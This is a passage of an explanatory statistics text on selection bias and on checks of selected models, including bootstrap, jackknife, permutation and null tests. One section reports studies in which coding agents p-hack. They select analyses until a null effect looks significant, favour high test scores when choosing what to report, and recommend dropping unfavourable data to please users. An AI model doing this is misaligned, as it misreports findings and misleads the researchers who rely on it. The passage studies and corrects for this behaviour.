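Researchers who preregister a study publish the hypothesis and the planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then compare the report with the plan and treat anything that wasn't planned as exploratory. If the plan includes only one test, the researchers don't need to correct for the number of candidates.

Preregistration works only if the researchers have not already looked at the data. In training research this is hard to verify, because someone can train 40 small networks in private, find a winning metric and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration cannot safeguard analyses that use large language models (LLMs), because researchers can try configurations until one gives the desired result. It proposes registering the analysis for the next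 model, which nobody outside the developer can have tried yet. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that a researcher choosing among models and prompts for labelling text could produce a false positive in 69.7 percent of cases, even with only seven top-performing models. A later section describes an interpretability study of a circuit that was preregistered.

New runs are the most direct test and are often feasible for small networks. After the 40 exploratory runs, the analyst writes down one metric, the expected direction of its effect and the convergence threshold, then trains networks with new seeds. If the predicted effect appears, the association has recurred with the same architecture and training data, but it may not hold for others.

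Selection bias can also lead the analyst to plan too few runs for this test. If the true correlation equals the estimate of 0.34, about 66 new runs give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But the true correlation is probably smaller. If it is 0.17, 66 runs give only about a 28 percent chance, and the analyst would need about 270 to reach 80 percent. A failed test on 66 runs is therefore stronger evidence against a correlation of 0.34 than against a smaller one.

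### How held-out data wear out

Held-out data give a fair test only while the analyst's choices do not depend on them. Suppose the chosen metric fails on the 20 held-out runs, and the analyst then picks the runner-up and tests it on the same runs. If the analyst continues until all 20 noise metrics have been tested, the probability that at least one passes is again 64 percent.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed this with an experiment inspired by Freedman's simulation. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 noise variables and a random label, and used half for training and half as the held-out set. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a small threshold in each. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted the label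 by adding up 500 of these variables, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. The classifier was more than 63 percent accurate on both halves, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new data.

The error comes from many small biases that add up. On the held-out half, a variable that passes the check is shifted in the right direction by about 0.015 standard deviations on average. Over 500 variables, the shifts add up to about 7.6, while the sum of the variables has a standard deviation of about 22.4. The total shift is therefore about 0.34 standard deviations, which gives the right answer 63 percent of the time. The analyst used the held-out set only to check single variables and never fitted the final classifier to it, but those checks were enough to make the final accuracy meaningless. According to Dwork and colleagues, checking the correlations by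 cross-validation or bootstrap would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data for both selection and validation.

They also give a general bound, based on the fact that an analyst who has received k yes-or-no answers from a held-out set can have followed at most 2ᵏ different paths. If each path has at most a 5 percent chance of giving a misleading result on fresh data, the chance of a misleading result after k answers is at most 2ᵏ times 5 percent. After five answers, this bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and the risk is lower for an analyst who ignores most of the answers.

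Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares its values on the training and held-out halves. If they roughly agree, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the held-out value is close to it. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy. When the researchers made 20 variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

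Thresholdout needs many observations, however. The number required grows with ln(m/β)/τ², where m is the number of questions, β the acceptable probability of failure and τ the acceptable error. For 20 questions, a 5 percent probability of failure and an error of 0.1, this term is about 600 before any constants. The method is therefore of little use with 20 held-out runs, but it could suit probing studies with many thousands of labelled sentences. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, mentions a related algorithm by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards, where entrants use the same test set repeatedly.

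### AI agents that search for findings

Coding agents are language models that write and run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. They make wide searches much cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four disputed scientific questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of belief for one side and instructions to analyse the data rigorously. It fitted 10 models in each of 10 rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

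Agents with opposite beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data. On the immigration question, they did so even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The groups barely differed in the first round, but the gap grew as they explored and again when they chose which model to report. Reviewing the reports did little to expose the problem. Of the 160 reports, 86 percent passed an AI review for major methodological errors, and for 78 percent of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers found no such error.

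These effects of belief may not occur in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment and found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used originally, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

But newer agents still selected results when the task rewarded it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, and set every effect of the programme to zero. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the details of the regression. The p-value was 0.05 or lower in 98 percent of reports from GPT-6-Luna, 88 percent from GPT-6.1-Sol, 74 percent from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54 percent from Claude Opus 5.5. When they ran GPT-6-Luna's finished code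 on new data with no effects, it gave significant results only about 4 to 6 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent expected by chance, so the false positives came from choosing among analyses and not from faulty code.

The prompt encouraged this, and the setting is extreme because there was no real effect to find. In a second experiment, the researchers used data from three published economics studies and replaced the real treatment with a shuffled or imaginary one. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 97 percent of 102 data sets.

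An agent has one advantage over a human analyst, which is that researchers can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate the conditional correction without knowing the selection rule. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's original analysis on each. Then they give the samples to fresh copies of the agent and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If u is the reported p-value, the correction is:

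corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Here a₁ is the share of copies that choose the analysis when its p-value in the sample is u or lower, and a₀ is the share when it is higher. If the results do not affect the agent's choice, a₁ and a₀ are equal and the p-value stays the same. On data from a 1994 study of minimum wages, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6 percent of samples where the p-value was 0.025 or lower and in 7.2 percent of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043.

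In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 to 5.1 percent. It needed 640 repeat runs for each data set, and in 19 of 99 cases no copy chose the original analysis again, which left nothing to estimate. It also reduced power. The corrected test detected a real effect 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a test named in advance. The method assumes that the agent selects similarly on small and large samples.

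Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests on their own, but unreliably. In the trials with no effects, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. But they never submitted the corrected p-value as the main finding, and few reports opened with it. The number of tests an agent counts also varies from run to run. When GPT-6.1-Sol analysed shuffled versions of the minimum-wage data, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

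Automated machine learning research has a similar weakness. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial classification task. Both systems had access to test results when choosing which experiments to report, and favoured those with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data, but the test set still became part of the selection, as in the experiment by Dwork and colleagues.

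Agents do not always behave this way. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no selection on the minimum-wage data and explicitly declined to report the smallest of about 30 p-values. Pressure from users may matter as much as the model. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company's agent that recommended removing readings from unfavourable days when, in several sessions, the people using it hoped for positive results.

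Complete records make such searches easier to detect. Luo and colleagues tested an automated auditor on papers with and without these flaws. It classified 51 percent correctly from the paper alone, about as well as guessing, and 74 percent when it also had the logs and code. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a complete log with a held-out set that is not used until the agent has finished searching.

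## Bootstrap and jackknife checks of a selected model

The remedies described so far need new runs, held-out runs or a count of the candidates. Analysts who have none of these often check a selected model by repeating the analysis on altered copies of the original data. The bootstrap draws new data sets at random from the original, and the jackknife leaves out one observation, or one group of observations, at a time. Both can show how much a result depends on the particular runs in the sample, but they can give false reassurance if the analyst applies them only to the selected model.

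### Repeating the whole search

One round of the bootstrap on the 40 training runs has three steps:

1. Draw 40 runs at random from the original 40, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Each run brings its convergence time and all 20 metrics with it.
2. Repeat the whole search on this resample: correlate all 20 metrics with convergence time and keep the best.
3. Record which metric won, its slope and its R².

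The analyst repeats these steps perhaps 1,000 times. Some runs appear several times in a resample and others not at all, so a resample contains on average about 25 of the original 40 runs, or 63 percent.

Analysts most often get the second step wrong. In *Adapting Prediction Error Estimates for Biased Complexity Selection in High-Dimensional Bootstrap Samples*, Binder and Schumacher say that the analyst must treat every resample exactly like new data, which includes choosing the model's complexity again. If the analyst of the 40 runs also tried several convergence thresholds and dropped odd-looking runs, they should repeat those steps in every round.

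Suppose the analyst bootstraps only the winning metric, which has a correlation of 0.34 with convergence time, and does not repeat the search in each resample. The bootstrap treats the original sample as the population, so the resampled correlations vary around 0.34 rather than the true value of zero, with a standard error of about 0.14. The correlation is positive in roughly 98 percent of resamples, and the metric lowers AIC in about 78 percent. The chance correlation is a property of these 40 runs, and every resample is drawn from those runs, so an analyst who reported these figures as evidence that the finding is robust would be mistaken.

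If the analyst repeats the search among all 20 metrics in each resample, the original winner comes first only about a quarter of the time, by a rough calculation.

### Inclusion frequencies and the number of models

A covariate's inclusion frequency is the share of resamples in which the selection rule picks it. Ideally, this would be 1 for every relevant covariate and close to the rule's error rate for the others. Real data rarely separate the two groups this clearly, because a weak covariate can be selected in some resamples but not others.

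The number of different models selected across resamples is another measure of instability. Austin and Tu (2004), in *Automated variable selection methods for logistic regression produced unstable models*, drew 1,000 resamples from data on heart attack patients and selected a model from each to predict who would die. They used backward elimination, which starts with all the covariates and removes the least significant one at each step, and got 940 different models.

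De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression*, found similar variety in the selected models. They drew 10,000 resamples from data on 411 patients with a type of brain tumour and applied backward elimination with a 5 percent cut-off to 15 covariates. The procedure selected 1,787 different models, none of them in more than 2 percent of resamples. It selected 5,154 different models from data on the lung capacity of 496 children, with 24 covariates.

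Some covariates can be selected consistently even when the resamples produce many different models. In the tumour data, three covariates had high inclusion frequencies, and most of the variety came from the others. Correlated covariates can also replace each other. If two metrics measure almost the same thing and either one helps to predict convergence time, each may be selected in about half of the resamples. Each then looks weak when judged by its own inclusion frequency, although nearly every model contains one or the other. De Bin and colleagues recommend counting how often a pair is selected together, separately or not at all.

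Inclusion frequencies also depend on the selection method. *Variable selection for inferential models with relatively high-dimensional data* compared ten methods on data with 337 covariates, using 500 resamples for each, and found that the same covariate could have an inclusion frequency above 90 percent under one method and below 10 percent under another. An analyst who tries several methods and reports the highest frequency is therefore dredging the data again.

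Some analysts keep every covariate with an inclusion frequency of at least 60 percent. This can produce a small model that predicts well, but it does not test whether a covariate is really related to the outcome. In the running example, the winning noise metric has an inclusion frequency of 78 percent if the analyst counts how often each metric lowers AIC on its own.

### Why noise passes more often in a resample

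Bootstrap resamples admit too many noise covariates, even when the analyst repeats the whole search on each resample. Across fresh data sets, a noise covariate's test statistic Z follows a standard normal distribution, with variance 1. In a resample, the statistic varies around the Z of the original data, again with variance 1, so its total variance across data sets and resamples is 2. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2016), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, prove this for a simple test of a mean, and their simulations show similar inflation for likelihood-ratio tests.

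AIC's threshold for Z, √2, is 1.41 standard deviations from zero in fresh data but only one in bootstrap resamples, because the standard deviation there is itself √2. The probability of passing rises from about 16 to about 32 percent. Other rules suffer in the same way:

| Selection rule | Noise covariate passes in fresh data | Noise covariate passes in a bootstrap resample, on average |
|---|---|---|
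| AIC | 16% | 32% |
| BIC, 40 runs | 5.5% | 17% |
| Test at 5 percent | 5% | 17% |
| Test at 1 percent | 1% | 7% |

In the running example, averaged over many possible data sets, about three noise metrics pass AIC alone in the original data and about six do in a resample. In any one data set, a metric that happens to have no correlation with convergence time passes in about 16 percent of resamples, while the winner passes in 78 percent.

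Janitza and colleagues demonstrated the effect with health survey data on 1,914 people. They shuffled the outcome, the level of a protein linked to inflammation, to remove any real relation to 28 covariates. At the 5 percent level, an average of 1.36 covariates were significant in the shuffled data sets, close to the expected 1.4. In bootstrap resamples of the same data sets, the average was 6.12.

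The inflation was larger for covariates with several categories, such as income bracket, because each category adds a parameter and more noise. A noise covariate with five categories passes a 5 percent test in about 31 percent of resamples, by the same doubling argument, compared with 17 percent for one with two categories. These probabilities sum to about 6.5 across all 28 covariates, close to the observed figure. When Janitza and colleagues ranked the covariates by their typical p-value in the resamples, those with many categories tended to move up the list. The same could happen in a training study that compares a numerical metric with a setting with several options, such as the choice of optimiser.

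Duplicated observations also cause a problem when the search includes cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Copies of the same run can end up in both parts, so the test data are no longer independent of the data used for fitting. Binder and Schumacher found that this biased the estimates of prediction error.

### Subsampling and stability selection

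Subsampling draws fewer observations than the original data set has, without replacement, so it creates no duplicates. A subsample of 25 runs is an ordinary small sample from the same population, so a noise covariate is significant in it at about the usual rate. In the shuffled survey data, subsamples had an average of 1.40 significant covariates, almost the same as the full data sets.

Subsampling also gave less varied results than the bootstrap in the comparison by De Bin and colleagues. The number of different models selected fell from 1,787 to 580 in the tumour data and from 5,154 to 927 in the lung data. In the tumour data, one model was selected in 16 percent of the subsamples. Models selected in subsamples predicted about as well as those selected in bootstrap resamples, which suggests that the extra covariates in the bootstrap models added little.

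Even when subsamples agree on a model, it may be wrong. De Bin and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets with six real covariates and 19 noise covariates. Backward elimination selected exactly the six real covariates in only about 0.1 percent of subsamples, and in a slightly smaller share of bootstrap resamples. Two of the weak real covariates were yes-or-no variables that applied to very few children, so they were hard to detect and the selected models usually omitted at least one.

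Smaller samples also reduce statistical power. In the unshuffled survey data, 17 of the 28 covariates were significant, while the average was 14.7 in subsamples and 18.4 in bootstrap resamples. Janitza and colleagues found that AIC tended to choose models that were too simple in subsamples and too complex in bootstrap resamples, so neither method shows how large a model AIC would choose in new data of the original size.

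Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection, which has an error guarantee, in *Stability Selection* (2008). It runs a selection method on many subsamples, each usually containing half of the observations, and keeps only the covariates selected in at least a threshold fraction of them. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that 100 subsamples seem to be enough in most situations and that Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9.

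Under certain assumptions, the expected number of falsely selected covariates is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of candidates, q the average number that the method selects in a subsample, and π the threshold. If the analyst of the 40 runs keeps only the best of 20 metrics in each subsample and sets the threshold at 0.75, q is 1 and the bound is 0.1 false selections. If the analyst instead keeps every metric that passes AIC alone, q is about 3 and the bound rises to about 0.9, which offers little protection. The bound depends on both p and q, so the analyst still needs an honest list of candidates and must apply the same selection rule each time.

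The noise metric that ranked first in the full sample does so again in about a quarter of half-size subsamples, well below the stability selection threshold of 0.75. But a threshold this strict would also often reject a metric with a true correlation of 0.5, which ranks first in only about 55 percent of 20-run samples.

The guarantee assumes that the method is no worse than random guessing and that the noise covariates are exchangeable, meaning that the method is equally likely to select any of them. Correlated training metrics can easily violate the second assumption. Shah and Samworth dropped both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) by repeatedly splitting the data into pairs of halves. Their bound limits the expected number of selected covariates that have a low probability of selection in a half-size sample. A covariate with no real relation to the outcome usually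 has a low probability, but the bound does not identify which covariates have a real relation. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) points out that the method's success also depends on how well it ranks the covariates.

### Correcting for optimism

The bootstrap can also estimate optimism, the amount by which a model fits the data it was chosen on better than it would fit new data. In each round, the analyst repeats the search on a resample, measures the winner's R² there, and then applies the same model, without refitting it, to the original data. The average difference between the two fits is the estimated optimism:

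optimism = (1/B) Σ (R²_b − R²_b,orig)

corrected R² = R² − optimism

Here B is the number of resamples, R²_b measures how well the model from resample b fits that resample, and R²_b,orig measures how well the same model fits the original data. R²_b,orig can be negative if the model predicts the original data worse than their mean does.

The running example shows how much it matters whether the analyst repeats the search. (The figures below are approximate and ignore the small error in estimating the constant.) If the analyst refits only the winner, its R² is about 0.138 in a typical resample and about 0.088 when the refitted model is applied to the original runs. The estimated optimism is the difference, 0.05. Subtracting it from the original R² of 0.113 leaves about 0.06, so the metric still seems to explain some of the variance.

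If the analyst searches all 20 metrics in each resample, the best one typically has an R² of about 0.23, twice the original figure, because the variance of the test statistic has doubled. On the original runs, these winners explain none of the variance on average. The estimated optimism is therefore about 0.23 and the corrected R² about −0.11, close to the winner's true R² of about −0.1 on new runs. The optimism correction works here because of the extra noise in the resamples, which also makes inclusion frequencies misleading.

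*A nomogram for predicting emergence agitation after laparoscopic high ligation* applies the correction to a complete search. It develops a model to predict which children will become agitated on waking from anaesthesia. The researchers screened the candidate covariates one by one and then used backward selection, which left 11. They measured accuracy by the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a child who becomes agitated than to one who does not. This probability was 0.835 in the original data. It fell to 0.793 after the researchers corrected it by repeating both stages of selection in 1,000 resamples, so most of the apparent accuracy remained. Six covariates were selected in more than 90 percent of the resamples.

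### Estimates that include the selection

The bootstrap can also show how much selection adds to the uncertainty of an estimate. Efron (2014), in *Estimation and Accuracy After Model Selection*, analysed data on 164 men who took a cholesterol-lowering drug. He modelled the fall in each man's cholesterol as a polynomial function of how much of the prescribed dose the man took. He considered degrees one to six and selected a cubic using Mallows's Cp, which is equivalent to AIC when the error variance is known.

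When he repeated the choice in 4,000 resamples, the cubic was chosen only 34 percent of the time, followed by the fifth-degree curve at 21 percent and the straight line at 19 percent. Standard errors that included this variation were typically about 1.5 times as large as those calculated as if the cubic had been chosen in advance.

The prediction for one man depended heavily on which curve was selected. The original model predicted a fall of 2.71 units, which was higher than the prediction in 76 percent of the resamples. The average prediction was 4.71 units when the cubic was selected, but negative for every other curve.

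Efron recommends averaging the predictions from all resamples, a method known as bagging or bootstrap smoothing. A small change in the data can make a single selected model jump from one curve to another, but it changes the average only gradually. For this man, the average was −2.65. Its standard error normally requires a second bootstrap within each resample, but Efron derived a formula that uses only the first set:

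standard error = √(Σⱼ covⱼ²)

For each observation j, covⱼ is the covariance, across resamples, between the estimate and the number of times that observation appears. The resulting 95 percent interval for this man was −13.3 to 8.0. The ordinary bootstrap interval, centred on the original prediction, was −13.0 to 18.4, about 50 percent wider.

Smoothing does not remove all selection bias. In the running example, suppose the analyst records the original winner's slope in each resample where it wins and zero in the others. On a scale where the original slope is 0.34, these values average about 0.13, still above the true value of zero. Efron's intervals also require a known selection procedure. When the procedure is unknown, he considers the wider intervals of Berk and colleagues appropriate. Wang, Sherwood and Li (2014), in *Discussion of “Estimation and Accuracy after Model Selection” by Brad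 Efron*, welcomed the work but described a general solution to inference after selection as extremely challenging.

### Leaving out one run at a time

The jackknife involves no random draws. With 40 runs, the analyst computes a statistic, such as a correlation, 40 times, leaving out a different run each time. Let θ̂ be the statistic from all n runs, θ₍ᵢ₎ its value without run i, and θ̄ the average of the n values of θ₍ᵢ₎. The jackknife estimates of bias and standard error are:

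bias = (n − 1)(θ̄ − θ̂)

standard error = √( ((n − 1)/n) Σᵢ (θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ̄)² )

The multipliers are needed because any two of the 40 reduced data sets share 38 runs, so their results vary much less than results from separate samples would.

The jackknife is particularly good at detecting a result that depends on one observation. Suppose 39 runs show no correlation between a metric and convergence time, and one run lies 5 standard deviations above the average on both. Over all 40 runs, the correlation is about 0.38, with a p-value of about 0.014. Removing the extreme run reduces the correlation to zero, while removing any other run hardly changes it. The jackknife standard error is about 0.4, larger than the correlation, and nearly all of it comes from the extreme run. The usual standard error formula for normally distributed data gives only about 0.14.

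The bias formula is misleading here. It gives about −0.14, so correcting for bias would raise the correlation to about 0.52. Leaving out an ordinary run slightly strengthens the correlation by removing a little scatter, and the 39 small increases together offset much of the large fall from leaving out the extreme run. The 40 correlations are more informative than either formula. A bootstrap would also reveal the problem, because about 36 percent of resamples would omit the extreme run and have a correlation close to zero.

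The analyst should then look into the run instead of automatically deleting it. It may have diverged or used the wrong learning rate, but it may also be the only run in which a real effect was strong enough to see. One run cannot show which is true, and new runs with similar values of the metric would be more informative.

### Leaving out groups, and where the jackknife fails

When runs come in related groups, leaving out one run at a time is not enough to show how much a result depends on one group. Suppose 35 runs show no correlation between a metric and convergence time, and five others, which all started from the same weights, lie 2 standard deviations above the average of the 35 on both. The correlation over all 40 runs is 0.33, with a p-value of about 0.04. Leaving out one of the five lowers it only to 0.29, because the other four remain, while leaving out all five lowers it to zero.

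The jackknife should therefore leave out whole groups of runs that share a source of variation, such as starting weights or a batch of hardware. The standard error formula stays the same, except that the number of groups replaces n. The bootstrap should likewise draw whole groups instead of single runs. With only a few groups, either method gives a rough standard error. Checkpoints from one run also form a group, and a later section covers how to resample them.

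The jackknife works well for statistics that change smoothly when the data change a little, such as a mean or a correlation. It fails for statistics that change abruptly, such as whether a metric was selected. If the analyst codes selection as 1 and rejection as 0, and the winner stays first whichever run the analyst leaves out, all 40 values are 1 and the jackknife standard error is zero. If the winner loses first place in one of the 40 cases, the standard error is 0.975. Neither figure is useful, since the same noise metric would win in only about a quarter of bootstrap resamples.

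Leaving out one run changes the sample too little to show how often another sample would select a different model. The delete-d jackknife, which is the same as subsampling, solves this by leaving out many runs at once.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A prominent dispute about language model training shows what happens when a bootstrap does not properly repeat the analysis. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

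L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error), N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. The other five symbols are constants estimated from the runs. According to this formula, the best model size is proportional to the computing budget raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β). The researchers reported a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

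Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate this method in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They then refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap resamples. Their estimate of a was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80 percent interval about 50 times as wide as the original. Because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the original would need about 600,000 runs (240 × 50²).

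Hoffmann and colleagues had also used the bootstrap, but their fitting program averaged the error over runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this after the replication appeared. The same fault occurred in every bootstrap resample, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. The results therefore hardly varied, and their narrow spread was not a valid measure of uncertainty.

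The correction lowered the implied ratio of training tokens to parameters from about 70 to about 20. The original ratio had contradicted both the other two methods and the ratio of 20 that the researchers had used to train their own model, Chinchilla. The new fit still left considerable uncertainty, since it was consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 for training budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

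The replication also shows the value of leaving out a group of runs. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs that had very little training data for their size and unusually high losses. Including these runs raised the estimate of β from 0.366 to 0.452 and its standard error from about 0.02 to 0.054. The estimate of a stayed at about 0.51, although its standard error rose to 0.032. The five runs therefore affected the estimate of β but not the replication's main conclusion.

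*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the original study's methods and results responded to various changes and concluded that the study's practical advice was robust. However, Czech and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), reported systematic biases in another of the three methods.

### Errors that every resample shares

The bootstrap detects instability, and the jackknife detects dependence on one run or one known group. Neither detects an error that affects all the runs the same way, because the error remains in every altered copy of the data.

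Suppose the analyst trained 20 runs with an old version of the code and 20 with a new one. The new version slows convergence and records one metric on a different scale, so convergence time and the metric are both 2 standard deviations higher. Within each version, the two are unrelated. Over all 40 runs their correlation is 0.5, with a p-value of about 0.001, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 metrics. The correlation remains positive in nearly every bootstrap resample, and leaving out any single run barely changes it. It disappears only if the analyst separates the two versions, which requires knowing that the version might matter.

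A wrong formula can be as stable under resampling as a correct one. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several sets of training runs. On one limited set, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.954, but its error score for the most distant predictions was 9.82, compared with 1.57 for the rival. On a fuller version of the same set, the scores were close, at 2.46 and 2.32. Resampling the limited set would show how much the Chinchilla formula's constants vary, but it would not show that another formula predicts better unless the analyst included that formula among the candidates.

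Chance can also produce a stable result if the search is large and the analyst resamples only its winner. The best of 16,000 noise features measured on 40 runs typically has a correlation of about 0.6 with convergence time. If the analyst tested only that feature in each resample, it would lower AIC more than 99 percent of the time. If the analyst instead repeated the search over all 16,000 features in each resample, the same feature would seldom come first, and the instability would be obvious. An analyst who has no record of the other 15,999 features cannot run that check. Nor can they run a permutation test, which shuffles the convergence times and repeats the search to see how strong a winner chance alone produces.

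## Null tests with shuffled outcomes and randomised networks

A null test repeats an analysis under conditions where the effect cannot exist, to see how strong a result the analysis still produces. To test a list of training metrics, the analyst can shuffle the outcome. To test a claim about what a network has learned, the analyst can examine a null network, which lacks the claimed mechanism, for example because its weights are random.

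### Shuffling the outcome

A permutation test of the 40 training runs has four steps:

1. Shuffle the 40 convergence times among the runs, leaving each run's 20 metrics in place.
2. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data and keep the metric with the strongest correlation.
3. Record the size of that correlation, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, perhaps 999 times, and compare the original winner with the recorded ones.

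The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a winner at least as strong as the original) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles. The formula counts the original data as one more arrangement, so p is never zero.

The best of 20 noise metrics exceeds a correlation of about 0.46 in only 5 percent of shuffles, so the best metric in the original data must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A single metric chosen in advance needs only 0.31. The best original metric reached 0.34, and about half of the shuffles produce a stronger correlation, so the p-value is about 0.50.

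Statisticians call this the maxT method, and *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) credits it to Westfall and Young. It has little advantage over Bonferroni's correction when the metrics are independent. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) shows that it is then equivalent to requiring a p-value below 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.00256, for each metric. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0025.

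The advantage is larger when the metrics are correlated, because shuffling the outcome preserves those correlations. If the 20 metrics were near-copies of each other, the threshold would fall from 0.46 to just above 0.31, while the Bonferroni threshold would stay at about 0.46. The test also doesn't require normally distributed convergence times.

The analyst can report every metric above the threshold, not only the highest one. *Multiple testing* (2026) proves that the probability of even one false positive stays at or below 5 percent, provided that shuffling does not change the joint distribution of the noise metrics' test statistics. This holds even if other metrics on the list have real effects.

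A permutation test corrects only for the steps that the analyst repeats on the shuffled data. If the analyst tried ten convergence thresholds, each run's ten convergence times should be shuffled together, and the search should cover all 200 combinations of metric and threshold. The result then accounts for the overlap between neighbouring thresholds, without an estimate of the number of independent comparisons. If the analyst had looked at 60 independent metrics and dropped 40 that seemed unpromising, the correct significance cutoff would be about 0.51, but shuffling with only the remaining 20 would still give 0.46.

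### What shuffling assumes

Shuffling assumes that the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them would be equally likely if the metrics had no relation to convergence time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes permutation tests as tests of exchangeability. A low p-value can therefore mean that a metric is related to convergence time, or that the runs were not exchangeable.

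In the earlier example, convergence time and an unrelated metric had a correlation of 0.5 because the runs used two versions of the training code. Shuffling all 40 convergence times together gives a p-value of about 0.02 after correcting for the 20 metrics, because mixing the two versions breaks the link between code version and convergence time.

The remedy is to shuffle only within each version, as *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) recommends when a background variable has a few distinct values. Every shuffle then preserves the difference between versions, and the metric's correlation is at least 0.5 in about half of the shuffles. Checkpoints from one run are not exchangeable either, because each closely resembles the one before it.

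### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known null test in brain imaging. The researchers placed a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan.

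Sixteen voxels were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and these tend to cluster because the processing blurs neighbouring voxels together. When the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. This held whether they controlled the probability of any false positive or the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among those reported).

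In a later journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used such corrections, compared with 9 of 42 researchers in one conference poster session. Many of the others used a stricter fixed threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues objected that analysts used the same cut-offs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000. AIC's fixed penalty of 2 has the same weakness.

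### A random network that seems to recognise sentiment

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar demonstration on BERT, a 2018 language model. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. In each layer, they extracted the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each with whether the review was positive or negative.

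Several combinations of layer and component had p-values below 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 reaches that threshold. An analyst who tested 20 unrelated components in each of 12 layers would get 12 such results on average. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and acknowledge that a standard correction removes this simplest case.

They also trained a simple probe to predict sentiment from the random network's activations, and it did clearly better than guessing on held-out sentences. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result, because the activations do carry information about sentiment. Each word starts as its own fixed list of random numbers, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains, and words such as "terrible" are more common in negative reviews. It would therefore be wrong to conclude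 from the probe's accuracy that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

### Testing against random networks

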